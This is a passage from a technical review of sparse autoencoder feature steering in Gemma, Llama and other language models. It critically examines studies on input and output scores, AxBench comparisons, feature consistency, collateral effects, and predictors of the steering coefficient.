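For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the highest activation of any feature on that prompt. Let $\ell^*$ be the token in $\ell$ that the model then ranks highest as the next token, $r$ its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The score compares the same quantity with and without steering:

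$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right) p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The rank hardly affects $S_{\text{out}}$, because even the token ranked 1,000th in a vocabulary of 250,000 gets a weight of 0.996. All 20 tokens are usually very unlikely after the neutral prompt without steering, so $S_{\text{out}}$ is close to the probability of the most likely one under strong steering. Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU.

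Two features from Gemma 2 show the difference between detecting input and changing output. One, in layer 8, fires on forms of "primary", which also fill its logit lens list. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Arad and colleagues steered with this feature as the model continued the prompt "She saw a". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes. At medium strength, it wrote about "a teacher who was responsible for teaching her son", and at high strength it mostly repeated "school". The other feature, in layer 22, has a logit lens list of "hair" variants, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At its best steering strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess".

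Arad and colleagues record the sentence about the teacher as showing no steering effect, which seems too strict. The "primary" feature does change the output by making the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary", which is naturally followed by "school". Its low output score means only that it doesn't promote the tokens on its own list.

They computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer, for a total of 2,600 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features between these two regions tended to score low on both.

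Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Those that did often promoted a word that commonly follows the one they detect. Steering with a "contact" feature produced "lenses", and steering with a "missions" feature produced "statement", as in "mission statement". Both words ranked high enough in the features' logit lens lists to count toward the output score. Arad and colleagues therefore suspect that even these features are less useful for steering, although their statistics on such word pairs cover only 100 to 200 pairs per model.

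### What the input score leaves out

The input score measures whether the token a feature fires on is also one that its decoder seems to promote, so a feature can detect input well and still score low. Suppose the tourism feature peaks on "hotel" and "resort" while its logit lens list contains only destinations. Its input score would be 0 even if it fired on every text about tourism. A feature that predicts "hair" should fire just before that word, perhaps on "long" in "her long hair", so "hair" would rarely be the peak token.

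The weight-based account in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* helps explain why early features pass this test. It reads a feature in two ways, both without running the model on any text. The logit lens lists the output tokens that the feature should promote. Multiplying the encoder row $w_i$ by the embedding matrix lists the input tokens that should activate it:

$$\ell^{\text{in}}_i = W_{\text{embed}}\,w_i$$

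A list counts as coherent if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of features have a coherent output list. The share is highest in the early and late layers, and the input lists follow a similar pattern.

In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the first layers have coherent input lists, but almost none do after the first third of the model. The share of features with coherent output lists rises from nearly zero at the start to over 50% in the last layer.

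The difference probably comes from the embeddings. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, while Llama uses separate ones. In Gemma's early layers, the direction for "the current token is 'primary'" is likely to be close to that token's embedding, so the logit lens ranks "primary" as the top output token. This would explain why the layer 8 feature has a perfect logit lens list but can't make the model write the word. In Llama, a similar feature would probably have an incoherent logit lens list and an input score near zero. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2, so their input score may not work on models with separate matrices.

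The weight-based account also suggests what some middle-layer features do. An attention head lets each token collect information from earlier tokens by comparing the token's query with their keys. If $q_i$ is the query that feature $i$'s decoder direction produces in the next layer, and $k_j$ is the key from feature $j$, their match is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the two vectors. Some features produce queries that match only a handful of keys. Deleting one of them changed the relevant attention far more than deleting a similar feature without this property, with median ratios from 43 to 2,161 across the tests. In Gemma 2, these matches are strongest in the middle layers, where both of Arad and colleagues' scores are low. Forcing such a feature on mainly changes which earlier tokens the model uses, and no list of words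 describes that effect.

Deleting features also provides some support for the logit lens. Removing a feature with a coherent logit-lens list changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, against 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features. Like Cho and colleagues' deletions of single-token features, this experiment tests features where they naturally fire. It also measures only the size of the change, so it doesn't show that forcing a feature on makes its token more likely.

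### Steering with high-scoring features

To test whether the output score predicts steering, Arad and colleagues generated 20 tokens after each of 50 opening phrases and counted how many were in the feature's logit lens list. They chose the best steering strength for each feature by weighing this count against the text's fluency, and excluded strengths that gave more than three such tokens per text.

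Without filtering, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average by about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average reached 1.1 to 1.4. Random subsets of the same size did not raise it significantly. Depth accounts for some of the improvement, since features from the later layers averaged about 0.8 even without a filter, but filtering helped within those layers too.

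This test is partly circular because it counts the same 20 tokens that the output score uses. A feature that makes "hair" likely after "In my experience," will probably also make it likely after "She saw a". A fairer test would compare the output with a description of the feature that is not based on those tokens.

### AxBench and the two- to threefold gain

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, provided such a test. They took 500 feature labels for each of two layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models, and steered with the matching features while the models answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for whether it contained the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

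$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0, so steering too hard can lose all the points. Jørgensen and Hansen later ran this kind of test with a "China" feature, and the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The answer got full marks for the concept, none for following the instruction, and 0 overall.

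The labels describe what activates each feature, so AxBench directly tests whether a feature that fires on X also makes the model write about X. SAEs did badly compared with much simpler methods. Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, did best. LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, and ReFT-r1, which learns one steering direction from labelled examples, also did much better than SAEs. DiffMean, which subtracts the average activation vector for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, did much better than SAEs at layer 20 but only slightly better at layer 31.

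The table gives scores for the 9B model. The last three rows come from the rerun by Arad and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, feature matching the label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, feature that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| SAE rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
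| SAE rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

For the row "feature that best detects the concept", Wu and colleagues ignored the features' labels. They used texts marked as containing the concept or not, and picked the feature whose activation best separated the two groups. Choosing a better detector this way hardly changed the steering scores.

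In Arad and colleagues' experiments, filtering features by output score improved SAE steering scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares their best filtered scores with AxBench's unfiltered ones, which gives ratios of 2.9 and 3.4. Their own unfiltered scores were 1.5 and 2.8 times AxBench's, so about three quarters of the total gain at layer 31 was present before any filtering.

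Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain the higher starting point. Their judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas AxBench used a GPT-4o model, according to Jørgensen and Hansen. Arad and colleagues also took many of their instructions from other datasets, including school mathematics problems, while AxBench describes using Alpaca-Eval, a set of general instructions. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels, they got scores close to AxBench's, which suggests the higher scores came from Arad and colleagues' set-up.

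This also weakens the comparison with other methods, because Arad and colleagues took the scores for those methods, including prompting and LoRA, from AxBench. At layer 31, filtered SAEs scored 0.470 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.401, but the new set-up might have raised ReFT-r1's score too.

Filtering also discards features along with the concepts they were meant to produce, whereas the other methods had to handle every concept. If each discarded feature scores 0, as an answer without the concept does, filtering at 0.1 improves the overall result at layer 20 only if it keeps more than 54% of the features (0.293/0.546), and at layer 31 only if it keeps more than 82%. The discarded features matter to someone who needs a particular concept, but not to someone who just wants a few features that steer well.

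Liu and colleagues took the lost features into account by plotting the average score against the share of features kept. They used AxBench's existing outputs and scores for 500 features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. In their own filter, a language model reads descriptions of what activates each feature and what the feature promotes. The area under the curve for this filter was 23.2% larger than for the unfiltered baseline and 30.5% larger than for the output-score filter. These figures imply that filtering by output score did about 6% worse than not filtering at all. The result covers a single layer of the smaller model, and the area combines mild and strict filtering, but it shows no sign of a two- to threefold gain.

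The output score may not be the best filter either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a selector based on changes in the model's confidence about the next token does better than the output score on all three models tested. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) instead looks for a predictor in the geometry of the decoder directions.

### The 2026 reply to AxBench

In a May 2026 reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen claimed in their title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They suspected the labels were at fault, so they replaced them with tags people had given to posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law.

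For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature fired. If the share was above a threshold $\tau$, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. To score how well a feature matched a tag, they used

$$F = \max_{\tau}\; \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct predictions, false alarms and missed posts. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and Jørgensen and Hansen set the constant $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss. They arrived at this value by trial and error. Their tentative explanation for why it works is that people tend to tag only a post's main topics, and a heavy penalty on false alarms favours a high threshold $\tau$, which ignores topics that a post mentions only briefly. They then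 dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches.

The steering experiments used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, with SAEs that had about 131,000 features and an L0 of 10 or 11. Each feature's steering strength was chosen from 20 values by cross-validation on 20 instructions. For several forums, the selected features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They still scored lower than prompting.

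The comparison with LoRA is biased in favour of the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on their new concepts, and they kept only the tags that some feature matched well, whereas AxBench drew labels from the dictionary and scored every method on them. Prompting also did better on these tags than on AxBench's labels, so the concepts were probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen's method failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope. The study shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that SAEs can compete with LoRA on an arbitrary concept.

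Removing its output-score filter lowered performance only modestly, so activations alone were enough to find good steering features. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the simpler labels can't explain the whole improvement. These results conflict with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations are of little use for predicting which features steer well, and with AxBench, where choosing better detectors did not improve steering.

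The conflict may be due to differences between kinds of feature, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. A text about baseball tends to stay on baseball, so a model that detects the topic can improve its predictions by making baseball words more likely. The word "primary" is seldom followed by another "primary". Features that detect a topic may therefore also promote it, while features that detect a single word may not promote that word. Jørgensen and Hansen's lowest threshold requires a feature to fire on more than 5% of a post's tokens, which favours features that follow a topic. AxBench scored each text by its highest activation on any token, so a feature for a single word could score well.

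### Features for concepts and features for functions

Even a feature that clearly affects the output may not change it in the same way each time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "value-like" features, which are for stable information such as the country a city is in, from "pointer-like" features, which are for operations such as copying. The term "pointer-like" comes from programming, where a pointer refers to whatever is stored in a given place.

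The researchers worked with three SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They looked for value-like features that could change the country the model gives for a city without changing other facts about the city. They searched for pointer-like features using tasks such as repeating random words, translating, and applying rules about invented categories ("every storpist is a stopin"). They kept features active on at least 90% of a task's examples.

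The pointer-like features strongly affect the model's accuracy on a task that requires matching words to labels given in the prompt. In the TopK SAE, deleting nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while deleting nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

Hoang and colleagues then deleted one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts. For context $a$, let $\Delta_a$ be the resulting change in the logits of all tokens. The consistency of the feature's effect over $n$ contexts is

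$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} \cos(\Delta_a, \Delta_b)$$

If deletion always changes the logits in the same direction, $C$ is 1. If it lowers only the logit for "apple" in one context and only the logit for "car" in another, $C$ is 0.

Very few features had effects in a single consistent direction. Only 3 of the 239 pointer-like features did (counting a feature once for each task that selected it), as did 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data. About 19% of the value-like features had effects that varied within a few directions, compared with about 1% of the pointer-like ones. Most features of both kinds fit none of the simple patterns.

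This makes sense for copying features, because the output has to change with the word being copied, and a fixed push can't specify which word that is. For value-like features, the result is less damaging to steering than it sounds. A feature for France might promote "Paris" in one sentence and "French" in another. Those effects point in different directions, but both are useful to someone who wants text about France. The study also deletes features at their natural strength, and a much stronger push might have a more uniform effect. It covers only a middle layer, where Arad and colleagues found that features tend to score low as both detectors and promoters.

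### What activating text says about steering

If a feature can detect something in the input without having a corresponding effect on the output, its strong activation on a text doesn't show that it controls the output. When a rewritten prompt changes the model's behaviour, deleting the feature while the model processes the new prompt would help show whether the feature was responsible.

Conversely, a good steering feature can be overlooked because of the text that activates it. A search for text that activates the "hair" feature might return many descriptions of people that stop just before the word "hair". Someone reading them could reasonably label the feature "physical descriptions" and never try it for steering toward hair. For a late-layer feature like this one, the logit lens list is a better guide to its effect on output.

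*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and steering on the same features. Ten AI agents searched for the best feature for each of 20 concepts in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using texts they wrote themselves. Tan and colleagues then tested the chosen features on new texts. The activation score is 100 if every text with the concept activates the feature more than every text without it, and 0 at chance. For the steering score, a judge rated how much of the concept appeared in the output. The score is the gain in this rating over both unsteered output and output steered in a random direction, as a percentage of the full scale.

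Reference features chosen by experts averaged 98.9 for activation but only 57.8 for steering. The agents' best averages were 92.9 for activation and 31.5 for steering. A feature that detects its input almost perfectly may therefore still steer poorly. The agents' lower steering scores may partly reflect how the steering strengths were set, because Tan and colleagues tuned the agents' features to avoid incoherent output but kept the experts' features at preset strengths.

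The two abilities are still related. The ten agents' rankings on the two scores have a correlation of about 0.73, but the scores are averages over all concepts, so this is weak evidence about individual features. The features that best separated Portuguese from other text also made the model answer in Portuguese, as one would expect if features for a continuing topic or language steer well.

A feature that fires more strongly does not always steer better. On Portuguese sentences, the feature chosen by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached activations of about 3.5 to 10, compared with 14 to 19 for the experts' feature, yet it scored slightly higher for steering, at 88.8 against 85.0. A less selective feature can also steer more strongly. For property listings, two agents rejected a feature because it also fired weakly on other advertisements. A third agent accepted it and got a stronger steering effect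 than the other two, but more than half of the steered outputs were degenerate.

Arad and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues all measured how features respond to input and how the same features change output, but none of them searched for the text that activates each feature most strongly. It is therefore unknown whether the features that text can activate furthest above their corpus maximum are better or worse for steering than others.

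## Predicting how a feature will steer from its properties

The text that activates a feature is a poor predictor of how the feature steers. Testing the steering directly is slow, because someone has to generate and grade text at several coefficients for every candidate feature. Researchers have therefore looked for properties that predict a feature's steering effect and can be computed from only the SAE's weights or a record of ordinary activations.

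A feature can steer well in one respect and badly in another. It may work at a low steering strength but have different effects in different texts, or it may work reliably but disturb many other features.

### Four measures of steering

One measure is the coefficient needed to produce a chosen effect. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues define it as

$$\alpha^*(i) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, i) - B(0) \ge T\}$$

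where $B$ is a score for the behaviour and $T$ is the required rise. If no tested coefficient is enough, $\alpha^*$ is only known to lie above the highest one.

Another measure is the strength of the intended effect. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) adds a steering vector at a range of multipliers, measures the model's tendency to show the behaviour at each, and fits a straight line whose slope is the strength. Both papers call their measure "steerability", although a high slope is good and a high $\alpha^*$ is bad.

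The two measures can rank features differently. Suppose feature A raises the refusal rate by 4 percentage points per unit of coefficient, up to a coefficient of 3, and then has no further effect. Feature B has no effect below a coefficient of 4 and raises the rate by 60 points from there. If $T$ is 10 points, A needs a coefficient of 2.5 and B needs 4, but B raises the rate by up to 60 points and A by at most 12.

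Consistency is how similar the effect is from one context to another. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, records the change $\Delta_a$ that steering causes in all the logits in context $a$, and compares it with the average change $\bar\Delta$ over $n$ contexts:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n} \cos(\Delta_a, \bar\Delta)$$

A second version ignores the sign of each cosine. If steering raises a set of logits by 1 in one context and lowers the same set by 0.5 in another, the signed score is 0 and the unsigned score is 1. Even unrelated effects score above zero, because each one is included in the average effect it is compared with. If $n$ effects have equal size and are perpendicular to each other, $S$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two contexts and 0.06 for 256.

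Duan measures collateral per unit of effect by counting the features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, then dividing by the average size of the logit change. The count includes features that carry the intended effect. For example, a Golden Gate Bridge feature should activate later features for San Francisco, but this measure would count them as side effects. The divisor likewise includes both intended and unintended logit changes.

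### How one decoder direction affects other features

Steering with feature $i$ changes the activation vector from $x$ to $x + \alpha d_i$. Let $\varphi_j(x)$ be the activation of another feature $j$, in the same layer or a later one. For a small push, a first-order expansion gives

$$\varphi_j(x + \alpha d_i) - \varphi_j(x) \approx \alpha\, \nabla\varphi_j(x) \cdot d_i$$

The gradient $\nabla\varphi_j(x)$ is the direction to which feature $j$ is most sensitive. The more $d_i$ overlaps with it, the more feature $j$ changes.

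In the same layer, the gradient of an active feature is its encoder row $w_j$, so the change is $\alpha\, w_j \cdot d_i$. If each feature's encoder row equals its decoder direction and has length one, $w_j \cdot d_i$ is the cosine similarity between the two features. For example, if two such features, A and B, have a cosine similarity of 0.4, steering with A at a coefficient of 5 raises B by $5 \times 0.4 = 2$, from 1 to 3.

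A similarity of 0.4 is realistic. Khan and colleagues selected features from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, and the average similarity between a selected feature and its closest neighbor was 0.39. The average over the 50 closest neighbors was 0.19, so a coefficient of 5 would change those neighbors by about 1 on average.

The approximation can fail in several ways. For example, if B is inactive, its gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no change. But if B's threshold is 0.5 and the push raises its pre-threshold value from −1 to 1, B starts to fire.

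A feature's encoder row can also differ from its decoder direction, and the formula compares one feature's decoder direction with another's encoder row. In the toy model from the first section, the decoder directions for the bridge and San Francisco have a similarity of 0.6. But clamping the bridge feature left the San Francisco feature at 2, because San Francisco's encoder row, $(-0.75, 1, 0)$, is perpendicular to the bridge's decoder direction. In later layers, the gradient also depends on the text, so the same steering change can activate a feature in one context and not in another.

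Decoder crowding is the average similarity between a feature's decoder direction and those of its nearest neighbours. It measures how much steering a feature could also affect its neighbours, but not the size of the actual effect.

### Predicting consistency and collateral effects

Duan took 300 features from one SAE in each of four models and added each feature's decoder direction, with a coefficient of 1, at the last token of 48-token passages from Wikipedia. Clamping each feature to a chosen value would have raised it in some passages and lowered it in others where it was already active above that value.

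The predictors include crowding and the lengths of the encoder row and decoder direction. Others describe how often the feature fires, which features fire with it, and the size and concentration of its direct effect on the logits (its logit lens scores). A linear model combined them to predict the results for features it wasn't fitted to. The main version leaves out how strongly the feature activates. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured values, using signed consistency and the plain collateral count.

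| Model | Consistency, from density alone | Consistency, from all predictors | Collateral, from density alone | Collateral, from all predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.09 | 0.59 | −0.05 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

Averaged over eight measures, the combined predictors beat density alone by 0.39 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia, 0.19 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama. Llama's average isn't fully comparable with the others because its eight measures are different. One of them is the size of the effect, which is easy to predict because decoder directions in this SAE vary in length, so the same coefficient adds a larger vector for some features than for others. Without that measure, Llama's average gain is 0.41.

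The best single predictor depends on the model. In GPT-2 it was crowding, which correlated at 0.47 with the collateral count. In Pythia and Llama, the size of the direct effect on the logits predicted collateral best (0.39 and 0.46). In Gemma, the length of the encoder row predicted consistency best (0.35). Crowded features were less consistent in Pythia, but crowding barely predicted collateral there. A rule learned on one model may therefore fail on another. Fitting a new rule requires steering with a few hundred features first, so predicting saves work only if there are many more features to choose from.

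To test whether the predictions help choose features, Duan ranked new features by predicted consistency and low collateral per unit of effect, then steered with the best and worst groups, of 25 to 32 features each, on new passages. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant before correction for the number of tests.

| Model | Consistency (unsigned), best and worst group | Collateral per unit of effect, best and worst group |
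|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538* | 3.49 and 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803* | 0.68 and 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214 | 0.433 and 0.450* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.209 and 0.281* |

The selection helped on both measures only in GPT-2, and the result for collateral there doesn't survive the strictest correction. To be useful, the selection also has to beat a random choice. In GPT-2, the selected features were more consistent than random ones, but the difference in collateral (3.49 against 3.83) wasn't significant. In Gemma, random features scored 0.434, almost the same as the selected ones, so the selection only avoided the worst features. When Duan switched to a Llama dictionary four times as large, the predictions stayed almost as good, but selecting features with the same predictors no longer significantly improved either measure.

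The main limitation is that the steering was extremely weak. In Gemma, the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering averaged 0.001, which is about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 52% of the time. In GPT-2 it was even smaller. At this strength, Gemma's features had almost no consistent effect to predict. The two groups' signed scores were 0.10 and 0.08, while unrelated effects would score about 0.06 over the 256 test passages.

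Stronger steering may change the results. At a coefficient of 2 in GPT-2, the selected features were still more consistent, but their advantage in collateral was no longer significant. The fixed threshold of 0.05 may be partly responsible. By the first-order formula, a later feature counts if its overlap with the steered direction is above 0.05 at a coefficient of 1, or above 0.025 at a coefficient of 2. Nearly every feature would count at a high enough coefficient.

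### Predicting the coefficient needed

Khan and colleagues used much stronger steering and measured its effect on behaviour. To find features related to refusal, they chose those that fired more on harmful requests than on neutral text, and dropped those that hardly affected the output. They steered at eight coefficients from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the lowest that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points.

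Their main predictor is a feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours. They call this neighbour density, but it is unrelated to activation density. A negative correlation in the table means that features with higher neighbour density tended to need smaller coefficients.

| Model and layer | Features that reached the target | Correlation among those features | Correlation with the others included |
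|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 88 of 100 | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, larger dictionary | 89 of 100 | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 73 of 100 | −0.51 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 73 of 75 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 54 of 100 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 of 300 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 of 300 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
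| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 of 113 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The strongest correlation, −0.546, is at layer 20 of the 9B model. Most of the headline correlations exclude the features that never reached the target, the ones a practitioner would most want to avoid. Including them more than halves the correlation at layer 22 of the 2B model.

On Qwen3-8B, the relationship was reversed. Crowded features were more likely to miss the target, and among the features that reached it, crowding made no difference. Khan and colleagues suspect the cause is how the SAE was trained, which used BatchTopK and filtered out some unusually large activations. But the Llama SAE also used BatchTopK, so BatchTopK alone can't explain the reversal.

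Even where the relationship holds, it ranks features only roughly. At layer 20 of the 2B model, 87 of the 88 features that reached the target needed a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5. A regression on the predictors explained almost none of the variation in the coefficient.

The correlation disappeared at layer 24 of the 2B model, the deepest layer tested in that model. However, the coefficient seems to multiply the typical size of the activation vector, which is about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore steered 2.5 times as strongly at layer 24 as at layer 22, and much of the output became incoherent. At layer 36 of the 9B model, almost half of the features never reached the target. Crowding may matter less in deep layers, or the range of coefficients may have been unsuitable for them.

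Another weakness is the refusal classifier, which looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and found only 57.5% of the refusals in a check of 160 outputs. Khan and colleagues argue that the true relationship is therefore probably stronger than the measured one, which would follow if the classifier's mistakes were random. But a feature that makes the model decline in its own words will seem to need a larger coefficient than one that triggers "I cannot". If the features that trigger stock phrases are also the crowded ones, the classifier exaggerates the relationship.

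The proposed explanation is that steering with a crowded feature also pushes its neighbours, which helps if they promote the same behaviour. In support of this, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of other features, which suggests that relevant neighbours matter more than crowding itself. But a feature whose neighbours point toward refusal probably points that way too, and this alone could lower the coefficient it needs.

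It's also unclear how many of the features detect anything related to refusal. In the condition with the strongest result, 59 of the 75 features never fired on 99 harmful prompts, even though the prompts came from the pool that the researchers had used to select the features.

### Are crowded features cheaper but messier?

Together, the two studies suggest that crowded features need a smaller steering coefficient but disturb more of their neighbours. The first-order formula makes this trade-off plausible, since the same overlap would cause both effects. Neither study demonstrates it, because Khan and colleagues left side effects to future work and Duan didn't measure the coefficient needed to change behaviour.

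No model clearly shows both halves of the trade-off. The best evidence that crowding increases collateral comes from GPT-2, which Khan and colleagues didn't test. Both studies include Gemma 2 2B, but Duan steered the base model at layer 12 and Khan and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned model at layers 20 to 24. Crowding alone also predicted the collateral count only weakly in Duan's Gemma experiment, with a correlation of 0.17. For Llama, the two studies used different SAEs and different versions of the model.

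Steering strength differs even more. Duan's coefficient of 1 added a vector of length one in Gemma. If Khan and colleagues' coefficients multiply the size of the activation vector, a coefficient of 3 at layer 22 added a vector more than 200 times as long. The first-order formula may hold for the shorter vector but fail for the longer one.

If steering activates a neighbouring refusal feature, Khan and colleagues count the result as easier steering, while Duan's method counts the neighbour as collateral.

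A smaller coefficient could also offset a crowded feature's extra overlap with its neighbours. Suppose a crowded feature has neighbours with a similarity of 0.4 and needs a coefficient of 2, while an isolated one has neighbours with a similarity of 0.15 and needs 5. Steering changes each neighbour by about 0.8 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure each feature's side effects at the coefficient where it first produces the intended behaviour. Khan and colleagues plan to do this, using tests of reasoning and truthfulness.

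### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, by Wang and colleagues, compares whole SAEs instead of individual features. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of L0. They scored each SAE's interpretability by testing its features' labels, and its steering by applying AxBench's method to 100 of its features.

The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE in a pair steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, in the sparsest SAEs, which had an L0 of about 50. It was not statistically significant at any other L0 and was slightly negative at the two highest.

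Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next token. For this they used

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$ and the sum covers the $k$ most likely tokens. They computed $C_k$ with and without steering and ranked features by the size of the difference. Average steering scores rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which may have inflated these scores.

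They report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after this selection, based on a correlation of −0.069. That correlation is between interpretability and the percentage improvement in the steering score, not the score itself. An SAE that steered badly at first has more room to improve in percentage terms. More interpretable SAEs could still steer better after the selection.

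The study doesn't show whether the more interpretable features within an SAE steer better than the others. Someone choosing between SAEs can treat interpretability as weak evidence that an SAE will steer well, particularly if its L0 is low.

### Steering with a feature's neighbours

If neighbours affect steering anyway, including them deliberately may help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) starts from methods that steer with many features at once. These methods usually rank features by how differently they activate on examples of wanted and unwanted output, then keep the top $k$. When a concept has split into several features, some may rank high and others low even though all would help.

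Their method takes the top-ranked features and adds the features most similar to them from a larger pool of candidates. Each added feature's weight is multiplied by its similarity to the closest top-ranked feature, so a feature with a similarity of 0.4 keeps 40% of its usual weight. The total number of features stays at $k$.

Liu, Wang and Zou tested this on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, using four ranking methods and three tasks: changing sentiment, reducing toxic language, and choosing between the model's knowledge and conflicting information in the prompt. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, by a median of about 1.2 percentage points and at most 4.5, and fluency hardly changed.

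The neighbours' similarity seems to matter. In one control test on reducing toxic language, replacing the neighbours with random features from the pool lowered the success rate from 70.2% to 67.0%, below the 68.6% of ordinary selection. Adding too many neighbours also weakened the effect. However, the ordinary methods' success rates in this control differ by up to about 6 percentage points from those in the main results, although the model and task are nominally the same.

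The improvement may partly come from stronger steering. Two perpendicular unit vectors sum to a vector of length 1.41, but if their cosine similarity is 0.4, the sum has length 1.67. Unless the researchers corrected for this, choosing similar features would also increase the steering strength.

Similar directions don't always have similar meanings. A feature labelled as strong frustration or anger had a similarity of only 0.20 with a neighbour for profanity, while a feature for differing values in relationships had a similarity of 0.44 with a neighbour for programming errors. The labels may be wrong, but crowding can't show whether a feature's neighbours would help or interfere, so someone has to look at what those neighbours do.

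### When steering takes a detour

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tried to reproduce the results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama Scope, and succeeded with some features. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

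Other features were harder to control. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. A tennis feature changed the answer to soccer at a coefficient of 1 and to tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at a coefficient of 5 but tea at 6, and the grammar began to break down at 8. A feature labelled "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at every strength tested.

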